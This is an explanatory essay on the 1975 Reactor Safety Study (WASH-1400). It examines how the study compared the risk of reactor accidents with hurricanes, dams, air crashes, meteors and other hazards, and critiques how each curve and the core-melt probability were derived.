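# The Reactor Safety Study's comparison of nuclear accidents with dam failures, air crashes and meteors (WASH-1400, 1975)

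## Reading the 1975 figures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full attempt to calculate how often accidents at American nuclear power plants would kill people, and how many. It is also known by its report number, WASH-1400, and by the name of its director, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. In the 12-page Executive Summary that opens the report, Rasmussen's team plotted its estimates for reactor accidents on the same graphs as hurricanes, dam failures, air crashes, meteor impacts and other hazards, and concluded that the risk to the public from reactors was "comparatively small".

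That conclusion had official backing for a little over three years. In September 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis judged that the team had understated its uncertainties and had claimed more in the Executive Summary than the main report could support. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates power reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the summary. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a short history published by the NRC, records that the reviewers also praised the study's methods. The episode still matters outside the nuclear industry because people still want to compare technologies that have no record of disasters, such as advanced AI, with hazards that have a long record.

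### Who made the study, and why

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the study in the summer of 1972. Congress then abolished the AEC, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over in January 1975, before the study came out.

The AEC wanted the study to answer an older report, WASH-740, in which Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that a worst-case accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. Nobody could attach a credible probability to such an accident. A 1965 update raised the estimate to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown, and the AEC did not publish it. When Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update, the AEC refused and promised a new study instead. Wellock (2021), the NRC's historian, writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC's general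 manager expected the new report to "bury" the old one.

The comparison with everyday hazards came from James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw public relations value in the project. Wellock traces the idea to Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles who had argued in 1969 for weighing all technologies on a common scale of risk and benefit. Ramey had a section making the comparison added to the plan before the team had done much of the work on accident probabilities, and that section became the Executive Summary. The AEC had therefore settled on the form of the argument before anyone knew the numbers, though this is not evidence that the comparison is wrong.

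Rasmussen worked on the study part-time as a consultant, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day as staff director. The first plan allowed for a few staff members and about $200,000, but 60 people, plus various consultants, spent three years and about $4 million on the study. About ten of them were AEC employees. The AEC gave Rasmussen a general charter and, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no other direction, but it paid for the work and housed most of it at its headquarters.

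About 50 plants of the relevant type were running in the United States, and none had had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. Commercial experience came to about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt, in which overheating melts a reactor's fuel. The team therefore had to calculate the frequency of deadly accidents from the failure rates of pumps, valves, pipes and operators, whereas for most of the other hazards it could start from a historical record. Before he took the job, Rasmussen had warned the AEC that the result would suffer from "a significant lack of precision".

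### How to read the curves

The fatality graphs in the Executive Summary are frequency-consequence curves. Each point pairs a number of deaths with the yearly frequency of events that kill *at least* that many people. For example, the team's figure for hurricanes at 1,000 deaths is one in 25 years, which includes hurricanes that kill 6,000. A curve can therefore only fall or stay level from left to right. The frequencies are long-run averages, so two "25-year" hurricanes can occur in successive years.

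Both axes are logarithmic, so each main grid line stands for ten times the value of the one before it. The horizontal axis runs from 10 deaths to 1,000,000, and the vertical axis runs from ten events a year down to one in 10 million years. An ordinary scale could hardly show hurricanes and reactors on the same page. If the hurricane frequency at 1,000 deaths were drawn 10 centimetres high, the reactor frequency would be 0.0025 millimetres high.

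On the figures' logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal ratios. If the study's reactor estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the correct curve would lie one grid line away on an axis that spans eight of them. An error of that size looks small on the page, but it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how many plants to build.

The curves also differ in slope. Between 100 and 1,000 deaths, hurricanes become five times rarer, reactor accidents ten times rarer and air crashes a thousand times rarer. The ratio between any two of these hazards therefore changes with the number of deaths, so no single number can describe how much more likely one is than the other.

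Figure 1-1 covers "man-caused" events: air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures and releases of toxic chemicals such as chlorine. Figure 1-2 covers tornadoes, hurricanes, earthquakes and meteors. Each graph also has a curve for 100 nuclear plants, the number the team expected to be running by about 1980. This curve counts only early deaths, those within about a year of the accident. The team left out road accidents, which killed some 50,000 Americans a year, because it lacked suitable data. Notes under the graphs give uncertainty factors. Multiplying and dividing an estimate by its factors gives the upper and lower bounds.

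Figure 1-3 plots property damage from $1 million to $100 billion. For the reactors, the damage is the cost of relocating people, decontaminating land and keeping contaminated food and water away from the public.

### "About 10,000 times more likely"

The Reactor Safety Study drew its best-known claim from the first two graphs, that non-nuclear events are "about 10,000 times more likely" than nuclear plants to produce large numbers of fatalities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also printed a table of frequencies at two death tolls, so readers can check the claim without reading values off a graph. The last two columns below show each frequency divided by the reactor frequency at the same death toll.

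| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths | Ratio to reactors, 100 deaths | Ratio to reactors, 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years | 50,000 | 500 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 years | 1 in 120 years | 6,300 | 8,300 |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 5 years | very small | 20,000 | none |
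| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 1 | 1 |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years | 1 | 1 |

The table has no row for dams, although the team listed dam failures among the accidents "much more likely" than nuclear ones. Readers have to estimate the dam figure from the curve.

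At 1,000 deaths, the four man-caused rows add up to about 0.015 a year (1/2,000 + 1/200 + 1/120 + 1/1,000), or one such event in roughly 67 years. The reactor figure is 0.000001 a year, which makes the ratio about 15,000. To the nearest power of ten that is 10,000, so the headline figure has a real basis in the team's numbers. At 100 deaths the same rows add up to 0.72 a year and the ratio is about 72,000. The ratios for natural hazards are about 45,000 at 100 deaths and 60,000 at 1,000. By these sums the headline figure of 10,000 is, if anything, too low.

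The Reactor Safety Study chose to compare reactors with a total for all non-nuclear hazards, which grows with every hazard added to the list. Comparing reactors with one other industry requires a single row of the table, and the rows differ widely. Toxic gas releases are listed as 1,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill 100 people, and also 1,000 times more likely to kill 1,000. For air crashes the ratio is 50,000 at 100 deaths and 500 at 1,000, because a crash that kills 1,000 people is so much rarer than one that kills 100. For meteorites the ratio is 1, a coincidence the team called interesting. The phrase "large numbers of fatalities" doesn't specify a death toll, so the reader cannot tell which of these ratios it refers to.

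Every ratio in the table also depends on the number of plants and on the reactor estimate, which is the denominator throughout. With 1,000 reactors, and no change in the risk from each, all the ratios would fall tenfold. The team rejected that projection for the year 2000 because they expected later plants to be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been, which was reasonable but was a forecast. If the reactor estimate were ten times too low, an air crash with 1,000 deaths would be 50 times as likely as a reactor accident of that size, and reactors would be ten times worse than meteorites. Even a good historical record of the other hazards could not show how safe later plants would be or whether the reactor estimate was right.

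The graph also cannot compare nuclear accidents with other hazards beyond 3,300 deaths, because the nuclear curve ends there. The largest accident in the study's calculation would kill that many people, with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year, or one in 10 million a year for 100 plants. This is the lowest probability on the graph.

The Reactor Safety Study claimed that nuclear plants are about 1,000 times less likely than other sources to cause accidents with comparable property damage. It estimated the chance of a reactor accident costing about $1 billion at one in a million per reactor-year, or one in 10,000 a year for 100 plants. It expected a $1 billion earthquake about once in 50 years, which is 200 times as often, and counted four hurricanes in that range over the previous 20 years, which is 2,000 times as often. The claimed factor of 1,000 lies between these two ratios.

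### Risk per person

The Executive Summary also contains a table of the average American's yearly chance of dying in various kinds of accident. Most of the entries are for 1969. A selection:

| Accident | Deaths in the year | Individual chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Falls | 17,827 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 160 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
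| All accidents | 111,992 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100 reactors | no figure | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The reactor entry is an average over the nuclear curve. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths, the average number of deaths per year is F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on, up to the largest possible accident. The team's average for 100 plants was 0.003 early deaths a year. It divided this by the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a reactor site, because in its calculation nobody farther away would suffer early effects. The result was a yearly risk per person of 2 in 10 billion, or 1 in 5 billion. Dividing by the whole population, as the team did for cars, would have made the reactor risk look smaller.

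The choice of which deaths to count had a much larger effect. In another table, for the same 15 million people, the team listed 2 deaths a year from reactors, against 8 from lightning and 4,200 from cars. That is almost 700 times as many reactor deaths as the 0.003 behind the first table. The difference arises because the main report's matching table includes latent effects, chiefly deaths from cancers that radiation causes years or decades after the accident. The risk of dying in a car accident is over a million times the reactor risk in the first table and about 2,000 times in the second. Reactors are far safer than cars in both, but the risk from lightning falls from 2,500 times the reactor risk to four times.

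The main report acknowledges another weakness of averages, which is that they have real meaning only when they represent many repeated events. No reactor accident had yet caused public deaths. The report gives the example of one accident that kills one person every year and another that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both average one death a year, but society generally views the single large accident less favourably. The frequency-consequence curves are useful because they show this difference, which the 1 in 5 billion average does not.

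The Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed a disclaimer at the end of the summary's opening section, stating that the study "has made no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and that a broader segment of society than the study team should make that judgment. Two pages earlier, the team had suggested that the comparison might help in deciding how far the country should rely on nuclear power.

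## Drawing the curves for dams, air crashes, meteors and other hazards

The frequencies for hurricanes, air crashes, dam failures and the other comparison hazards come from chapter 6 of the main report. Rasmussen's team drew nine curves there in about four pages of text and wrote that they rest on "observations of actual occurrences (plus some small extrapolation)". That is a fair description of the hurricane curve. For dams, earthquakes and air crashes, it holds only up to the worst event on record, and each curve extends well past that event. It does not fit the meteor or toxic gas curves at all.

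### Counting hurricanes

The team took a Department of Commerce list of 51 hurricanes that struck the United States between 1900 and 1972 and ranked them by deaths. To get a point on the curve, it counted the storms that killed at least a given number of people and divided by the 73 years of the record. Five hurricanes killed more than 400 people, so the frequency at 400 deaths is 5/73, or 0.068 a year (about one every 15 years). Thirty-two killed 11 or more, which gives 32/73, or 0.44 a year.

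Only two storms on the list killed more than 1,000 people, one at Galveston in 1900 (6,000 deaths) and one in September 1928 (1,836). Two in 73 years is about one every 36 years. The Executive Summary gives one every 25 years, presumably because the team drew a smooth line that passes a little above that point.

Counting this way requires no theory of hurricanes, but it assumes that the average rate stays the same. The team knew this was doubtful. It wrote that warning systems had made another Galveston considerably less likely, but that population growth in the eastern states could make a severe storm deadlier than any before it. It left the curve unchanged, which seems to have been a good decision. At a rate of one every 25 years, about two hurricanes should have killed 1,000 or more Americans in the half-century since the record ended. Katrina did in 2005, and by the official estimate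 Maria did in Puerto Rico in 2017.

### How much a count can bear

A count of rare events depends partly on luck, and the team used the Poisson distribution to work out how much. This is the standard description of events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If a record contains r events, the upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing r or fewer. The lower bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing r or more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission printed the resulting factors in a small table:

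| Events counted | For the lower bound, divide by | For the upper bound, multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The top row can be checked by hand. If the expected number of events in the record were 4.7, the chance of seeing one or none would be about 5 per cent. If it were 0.05 (1/19.4), the chance of seeing at least one would also be about 5 per cent.

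That row explains the note under the Executive Summary's graphs, which gives the uncertainty of the comparison hazards as "factors of 1/20 and 5". The worst event in any record happened only once, so the factors at that point are always 4.7 and 19.4, which the team rounded. Galveston was one storm in 73 years, so the frequency of a hurricane that kills 6,000 could be anything from once in 15 years to once in 1,400.

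The factors cover only random variation in the count. They don't allow for a rate that changes over time, for a faulty list, or for data from countries with different buildings and aircraft. They also can't be used beyond the worst recorded event, because the team's formula multiplies an estimated rate, and that estimate is zero when no events have been recorded. Zero events in T years still gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/T on the rate, but no lower bound above zero. For a 73-year record, that allows any frequency from one in 24 years down to zero.

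The note under the Executive Summary's graphs gives uncertainty factors for the largest recorded event, with less uncertainty for smaller ones. It has no factors for larger events, although several of the curves extend to ten or a hundred times as many deaths. In chapter 6, the team repeated the reference to these confidence bounds under the meteor and chlorine graphs, although it hadn't drawn those curves from counted events.

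### Past the worst recorded event

| Hazard | What the team counted | Deaths in the worst event | How it extended the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 51 US storms, 1900–1972 | 6,000 | By extending the line |
| Tornadoes | US tornadoes, 1925–1971 | 689 | Hardly at all |
| Earthquakes | 14 US earthquakes, 1900–1972 | 750 | With a forecast for Los Angeles and foreign experience |
| Meteors | Nothing | None | With a calculation for the whole curve |
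| Air crashes | 16 US crashes, 1960–1973 | Under 200 | With an estimate for crashes into crowds |
| Explosions | 44 worldwide, 1925–1971, halved | 1,100 | By extending the line |
| Dams | 8 US failures, 1889–1972 | 2,000 | By extending the line, with a calculation as a check |
| Fires | US fires since 1900 | 602 | By extending the line |
| Toxic gas | Almost nothing | 1 | With a model of a chlorine spill |

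The Executive Summary gives four frequencies for man-caused accidents at 1,000 deaths. The air-crash and toxic-gas figures come from models, and the team got the fire figure by extending a line past the Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903. None of the four comes from counting American disasters of that size.

The explosion figure comes from a thin record of 44 explosions worldwide. Half of them happened in the United States, so the team used the worldwide list for the shape of the curve and halved the frequencies. Only one of the 44 killed more than 1,000 people, probably the blast that destroyed part of Cali, Colombia, in 1956. Halving one event in 47 years gives about 0.01 a year, close to the summary's figure of one in 120 years. The worst American explosion of the period, at Texas City in 1947, killed about 580. The halving is reasonable if American explosions have the same spread of death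 tolls as foreign ones, but 22 American explosions are too few to show whether that holds for the deadliest ones.

The choice of categories could also make the other hazards look too safe. In June 1904 the steamboat *General Slocum* burned in New York's East River and killed about 1,000 people, far more than the Iroquois fire. The study had no curve for ships, so it left this disaster out. One such event in 73 years is a frequency of 0.014 a year, about equal to the total for the four man-caused rows at 1,000 deaths.

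The team raised the earthquake curve above the historical record. Of the 14 earthquakes on its list, three killed 100 or more people and none killed 1,000. The deadliest was the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, which the team put at about 750 deaths and thought would do far more harm in the 1970s. The team then used an estimate by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that a Los Angeles earthquake of a size expected about once a century would kill 10,000 to 20,000 people. It applied this estimate to the whole country, reasoning that earthquakes are much more frequent in California than elsewhere. The curve continues to 100,000 deaths, more than a hundred times the worst toll on the list. In support, the team cited the Tokyo earthquake of 1923, which killed 143,000, and the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, which nearly broke the Van Norman Dam, whose failure could have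 killed 70,000.

Later evidence is mixed. Historians now put the 1906 toll at about 3,000, so the record did contain an earthquake with more than 1,000 deaths, which supports the adjustment. But the summary gives a rate of one earthquake with 100 or more deaths every 20 years, and the United States has not had one since 1964. If that rate were right, the chance of a gap of 50 years or more would be about 8 per cent.

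Raising the earthquake curve makes reactors look better by comparison. I don't think this was the motive, because the team gave good reasons for it. But the summary's "1 in 50 years" for 1,000 deaths is a judgment about modern California, listed in the same column as frequencies the team counted.

The toxic-gas curve comes entirely from a model. Railway accidents that released a large part of a tank car's chlorine happened at least once every ten years, but they had killed only one person in 50 years. J. A. Simmons and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), therefore calculated what such an accident might do. They assumed that a car released 90 tons of liquid chlorine, that accidents were equally likely anywhere along the routes, and that the population beside the track was spread as it is in Ohio. They used average eastern winds to calculate the area where the gas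 would be lethal. Allowing for evacuation substantially changed the results only for the worst accidents, apparently because the evacuation model included a delay before people left.

The summary estimates that a toxic release kills 100 or more people once in 100 years, so roughly one large spill in ten would be that deadly. The deadliest American chlorine spills since then, at Youngstown, Florida, in 1978 and Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, killed eight and nine people. That doesn't refute the model, because there would still be about a 35 per cent chance of ten spills in a row without such a disaster. The curve also leaves out chemical plants, such as the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands in 1984.

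The property-damage curves required still more guesswork. The team used only hurricanes from 1952 to 1972 because the value of exposed property had grown so quickly. It valued burned forest at $1,000 an acre. Since nobody had estimated the property damage from meteors, the team assumed the same ratio of damage to deaths as for earthquakes.

A defender of the study could say that extending the curves was the only fair course. The conference paper *Reactor Accident Risks in Perspective* argues similarly that because large nuclear accidents are hypothetical, they should be compared with hypothetical accidents from other energy sources, many of which would be far worse. Stopping the other curves at their worst recorded events while extending the nuclear curve to accidents that had never happened would indeed have biased the comparison against reactors. But at high death tolls, the comparison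 is between two calculations, and neither is as reliable as the hurricane record.

### Dams

The eight dam and levee failures on the team's list killed 2,919 people, about 2,000 of them at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in 1889. Five of the eight killed 100 or more people, an average of one every 17 years, and only Johnstown killed more than 1,000.

To see what might lie beyond Johnstown, the team made a short calculation. The country had over a hundred major dams, and P. F. Gast of Argonne National Laboratory had put their failure rate at about one in 10,000 per dam per year. At least 20 per cent of them had large populations downstream. This share came from Ayyaswamy (1974), in *Estimates of the risks associated with dam failure*, a 375-page UCLA study for the Atomic Energy Commission. The team then supposed a 50 per cent chance that the failure of such a dam would kill 10,000 people:

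20 dams × 0.0001 failures per dam per year × 0.5 = 0.001 a year

That is one disaster in 1,000 years, and the team wrote that it "agrees quite well" with the line through the historical data.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Johnstown is the only event supporting the line beyond 450 deaths, and the Poisson band around a single event spans a factor of about 90, so a calculated result five times higher or ten times lower would also have agreed. Two of the calculation's three inputs are minimums ("over a hundred", "at least 20%"), and the third is an assumption.

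The two methods also cover different dams. The deaths in the historical record came largely from structures such as the neglected earth dam above Johnstown and the coal-waste bank at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 125 people in 1972. The calculation covers about 20 major dams above cities. If both are right, the two risks should be added. That would only double the frequency, a small change on a logarithmic graph, but because the figures cover different dams, neither confirms the other. Gast also probably got his failure rate by counting past failures, in which case the two figures share some data.

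The list also contains mistakes. It dates the failure of the Mill River dam in Massachusetts to 1894, but the dam broke in 1874, before the period the record covers. The entry for 1900, with eight deaths at Austin, Pennsylvania, seems to merge two disasters. A dam at Austin, Texas, failed that year, and the one at Austin, Pennsylvania, failed in 1911 and killed 78. The list also omits the Canyon Lake dam at Rapid City, South Dakota, which failed in June 1972. NS Energy's *Historic dam failures in the US* gives estimates of its death toll from 33 to 237. These errors may offset one another in the count of failures with 100 or more deaths, since correcting them removes Mill River and may add Canyon Lake.

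*Life Safety Consequences of Dam Failures in the U.S*, compiled by the National Performance of Dams Program at Stanford University, puts the rate of fatal dam failures at 0.38 a year. This is about four times the rate on the team's list, so the list missed most of the small ones. The compilation counts 3,432 to 3,736 deaths, or about 21 or 22 a year, excluding failures of dams that hold mining waste. The Johnstown flood alone accounts for 2,209 of these deaths, about three-fifths of the total, so the average is a poor guide to the next century.

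The failure rate also changes with a dam's age. The National Performance of Dams Program finds that about 12 per cent of failures happen while the reservoir first fills or within the first ten years, and over 10 per cent at dams that are at least 100 years old. The team's single rate of one in 10,000 doesn't account for this.

Teton Dam in Idaho failed in June 1976, eight months after the study came out, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. NS Energy puts the toll at 11 deaths and over $1 billion of damage. The team's figures imply about one failure per century among the hundred major dams, so a failure within a year of the study looks unlikely under that estimate. But Teton was the only American dam of its size to collapse in the 50 years after the study. The team's rate gives an expected half a failure over that period, which is consistent with the one that occurred.

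Dam-safety law changed too. Most states had no substantive laws before the failures of the 1970s, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials. Since 1972 no American dam failure has killed 100 people, although about three such failures would have been expected at the old rate. The laws may have worked, but even if the rate had not changed, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of such a gap.

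The worst dam disaster in history happened in August 1975, two months before the study appeared, when a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao and Shimantan dams and dozens of smaller ones in Henan Province, China. About 26,000 people drowned, and the toll may reach 230,000 including deaths from the famine and epidemics that followed. The Chinese authorities kept the scale of the disaster secret for years, so Rasmussen's team could not have used it. In September 2023, two dams above Derna, Libya, collapsed in a storm and killed thousands of people, perhaps over 10,000. These floods make the team's range of 1,000 to 100,000 deaths per failure look realistic, but they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen in the United States, where the dams, warning systems and storms are different.

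The team counted levees along with dams, which makes the deaths from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 hard to classify. Many of the victims in New Orleans drowned because levees and floodwalls gave way. If those count as dam and levee deaths, the United States has had two such disasters with about 1,000 deaths or more since 1889, and the team's frequency at that toll is about right. If they count as hurricane deaths, it has had one. Chapter 6 includes a warning that natural and man-made hazards overlap in this way, but the team still plotted them on separate graphs.

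In a 1980 letter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety told Commissioner Victor Gilinsky that "essentially no risk estimates are available" for large hydroelectric accidents.

### Air crashes

Between 1960 and 1973 there were 67 airliner crashes worldwide with 50 or more deaths, 16 of them in the United States. From the American data the team calculated 1.2 crashes a year with more than 50 deaths, 0.47 with more than 100 and 0.11 with more than 150. The last figure is based on only one or two crashes in 14 years, so its Poisson uncertainty factors are already large.

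Nearly all the victims were on board, and the team noted that the curve should therefore end at about 350 deaths, the capacity of the largest aircraft. The team extended it because aircraft can also kill people on the ground, as one crash in the record had killed 71 that way. David Okrent, a nuclear engineer at UCLA, had estimated how often an airliner might hit a football stadium or racetrack, and the team added one point to represent his results. The whole curve beyond about 350 deaths depends on that point, including the summary's figure of one crash with 1,000 deaths in 2,000 years. The team thought the extension reasonable because the country has so many theatres, shopping centres and stadiums.

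The studies of dams, crowds and chlorine have consecutive UCLA report numbers and date from the spring of 1974. They came from the engineering school where Chauncey Starr, who had inspired the comparison, had been dean. The man-caused curves therefore have fewer independent sources than they appear to on the graph, though this doesn't make the studies wrong.

The part of the curve based on the team's counts predicted accidents well until 2001 and then failed. From 1976 to 2001 the United States and its coastal waters had about 11 accidents with more than 100 deaths, and the team's rate of 0.47 a year predicts 12. The last was American Airlines Flight 587, which crashed in Queens, New York, in November 2001 and killed 265 people. There were no others for more than 20 years, although Americans were flying far more than in 1973. At the old rate, the chance of 20 years without such an accident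 is about one in 12,000, so the rate must have fallen. The Poisson band could not allow for this change because it assumes a constant rate.

Air crashes soon exceeded the limit of 350 deaths. Two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people, and a Japan Airlines 747 carrying more than 500 people crashed in 1985, killing 520. Okrent's scenario also happened on a smaller scale in 1996, when a cargo plane ran into a market in Kinshasa and killed more than 200 people on the ground.

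No accidental crash has killed 1,000 people anywhere. On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center and killed about 2,750 people. The team's curve covered only accidents, so strictly the attack is not evidence against it. Still, anyone who used the curve to estimate how often aircraft kill 1,000 Americans for any reason would have got once in 2,000 years, and the attack came 26 years after the study.

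### Meteors

The Reactor Safety Study had no death toll from meteors to count, so it used calculations that V. E. Blake of Sandia Laboratories had made in 1968 of how often impacts would occur worldwide and how many people they would kill. It also mentioned the 1908 explosion over Siberia, which left no crater, and the ancient crater in Arizona. The study divided Blake's frequencies by 16 because the United States has 6 per cent of the world's land. Dividing by population would have changed little, since the country then had about 5 per cent of the world's people.

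Multiplying the Executive Summary's meteor frequencies by 16 gives worldwide estimates of about one impact with 100 or more deaths every 6,000 years and one with 1,000 or more every 60,000 years.

Current estimates suggest this is too low. According to NASA, an object the size of a football field strikes the Earth about once in 2,000 years and does significant damage to the area it hits. Most of these objects would hit ocean or nearly empty land. If, for illustration, one such impact in ten killed 1,000 people, a disaster of that size would happen every 20,000 years, three times as often as in Blake's calculation. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 metres across. It injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass, and killed nobody.

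The averages differ more. The US National Academies estimated in 2010 that asteroids kill 91 people a year worldwide, averaged over a very long period. The area under the study's curve, scaled up to the whole world and cut off at a million deaths, gives about 0.2 deaths a year. Most of the gap probably comes from impacts that would kill many millions, far beyond the right-hand edge of the graph. The study's curve and the modern average could both be roughly right about the impacts they cover, but the graph leaves out most of the danger.

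Meteors also differ from hurricanes because astronomers can look for them in advance. Surveys have found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Each asteroid that astronomers rule out lowers the current risk but doesn't change the long-run frequency of impacts.

### The curves redrawn in 1981

Coppola and Hall (1981), in *A Risk Comparison*, reexamined chapter 6 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where the commission was funding research on safety criteria. They looked for newer data on the hazards Rasmussen's team had covered and added floods, ships, railways, mines, motor vehicles and the transport of liquefied gas. Their marine record runs from 1959 to 1978, so it still omits the *General Slocum*. They did not study meteors.

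Coppola and Hall's most useful change was to draw a solid line where they had counted events and a dashed line where they had extrapolated or used a model, so readers can quickly see which parts are based on recorded events. The curves for chlorine, liquefied gas and nuclear power are dashed throughout, as are the far ends of the natural-hazard curves. In most cases Coppola and Hall also drew separate curves for the United States and the rest of the world, whereas Rasmussen's team had sometimes scaled one to get the other.

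They compared only deaths because most events with ten or more deaths are in some catalogue, whereas damage is harder to estimate. They explained that damage estimates for hurricanes and floods are usually accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and that the only certain figure for an air crash is the value of the aircraft. This is a reason to trust the Executive Summary's graph of property damage less than its graphs of deaths.

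Coppola and Hall also point out that all the catastrophes on their total curves, natural and man-made, account for fewer than 1,000 American deaths a year, less than 0.1 per cent of all deaths. Ordinary accidents, which mostly kill one person at a time, cause about 100 times as many deaths as these catastrophes.

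## Calculating the nuclear curve and choosing which deaths to count

The nuclear curve, dashed entirely in Coppola and Hall's version, comes from a two-stage calculation. Rasmussen's team first estimated how often a reactor's core would melt and how much radioactivity would escape, then how many people the radioactivity would kill.

The team analysed two plants in detail and applied the results to all 100. Surry, in Virginia, was a pressurized water reactor, which keeps its cooling water under so much pressure that it cannot boil. Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, was a boiling water reactor, which lets the water boil and sends the steam to the turbine. About two-thirds of the 100 plants were of Surry's type. The team thought that generalizing from these two plants would overstate the risk somewhat, because most of the 100 would be newer.

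### From a first failure to a melted core

Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel go on producing heat, at first a few per cent of the normal output. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel heats to about 5,000°F and melts. A core melt therefore requires a break in the cooling circuit or a "transient" (any event that requires a shutdown), followed by the failure of the systems that should cool the core or shut the reactor down. Reactors averaged about ten transients a year each, mostly minor.

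An event tree starts from the initial failure and splits at each safety system into success and failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's simplified tree for a broken pipe splits on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that wash radioactivity out of the air work, and whether the containment building holds. The frequency of any path is the frequency of the break multiplied by the chance of each failure along the path.

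Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, and often they are not. Emergency pumps cannot run without electricity, so losing power also means losing emergency cooling. The team therefore calculated the frequency of that path by multiplying the frequency of the pipe break by the chance of losing power, with no separate factor for pump failure. Also multiplying by, say, a 1 in 100 chance that the pumps fail would make the answer 100 times too low. When one cause disables several components, engineers call it a common cause failure.

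A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the failure of a whole system and looks for everything that could cause it, down to parts with known failure rates. In the team's example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating current or the direct current fails. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing power is about 0.002. The alternating current fails only if both the grid and the plant's diesel generators fail, so the analyst multiplies those two chances. Reactor experience was too short to supply most of the failure rates, so the team took many from coal and oil power stations and chemical plants.

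One path for Surry shows how the parts fit together:

1. The plant loses power from the grid about 0.2 times a year.
2. The backup system that removes the core's heat then fails 1.5 times in 10,000. This figure is higher than it would otherwise be partly because Surry's two reactors share a diesel generator that can serve only one of them at a time.
3. In 0.2 of cases the grid does not come back within about an hour, which is too late to save the core. The frequency so far is 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2, or 6 in a million per reactor-year.
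4. In half of those cases, power returns within one to three hours, in time for the systems that protect the containment. That leaves 3 in a million.
5. The containment bursts under pressure in about 0.6 of the remaining cases, which gives roughly 2 in a million for one of the worst kinds of release.

The first and third figures come from experience with the grid, and the second comes from a fault tree. The 0.6 comes from an analysis of the physics inside a containment building during a core melt, which nobody had ever observed.

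The team found about 1,000 paths to a core melt, but a few of them accounted for most of the total probability. It calculated that at Surry, pipe breaks between half an inch and two inches wide would lead to a core melt once in 50,000 reactor-years, and breaks wider than six inches once in 330,000. The small breaks were ten times as common as the large ones, and the pumps needed to handle them were not much more reliable. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, complained that the agency's research and regulation still took too little account of small breaks, transients and human error, three years after the team had shown their importance.

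The probabilities of the paths add up to about one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years for reactors like Surry and one in 34,000 for reactors like Peach Bottom. The average, weighted by the number of plants of each type, is one in 20,000. For 100 plants, that means an average of one core melt every 200 years, or about a 14 per cent chance of at least one in 30 years.

### How far to trust one in 20,000

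The team made a rough check separate from its calculation. Commercial and military power reactors together had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, which suggested a rate below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The team's estimate was only 20 times lower than that. Large accidents are usually rarer than small ones, and the team wrote that power reactors had not had even small accidents or abnormally hot fuel. It concluded that the true rate should not be much higher than its estimate.

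The team's count of 2,000 reactor-years without a core melt left out two accidents. In 1961 the core of SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, partly melted and vaporized, and three operators died. In 1966 some of the fuel melted at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium. The team had grounds for leaving them out, since neither was a large water-cooled plant. But most of the 2,000 reactor-years came from naval reactors, which were not large commercial plants either, and Lewis and colleagues called that experience "of questionable applicability". One core melt in 2,000 reactor-years would be ten times the team's rate. Commercial plants alone had run for 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which excludes only rates above about one in 70 per reactor-year.

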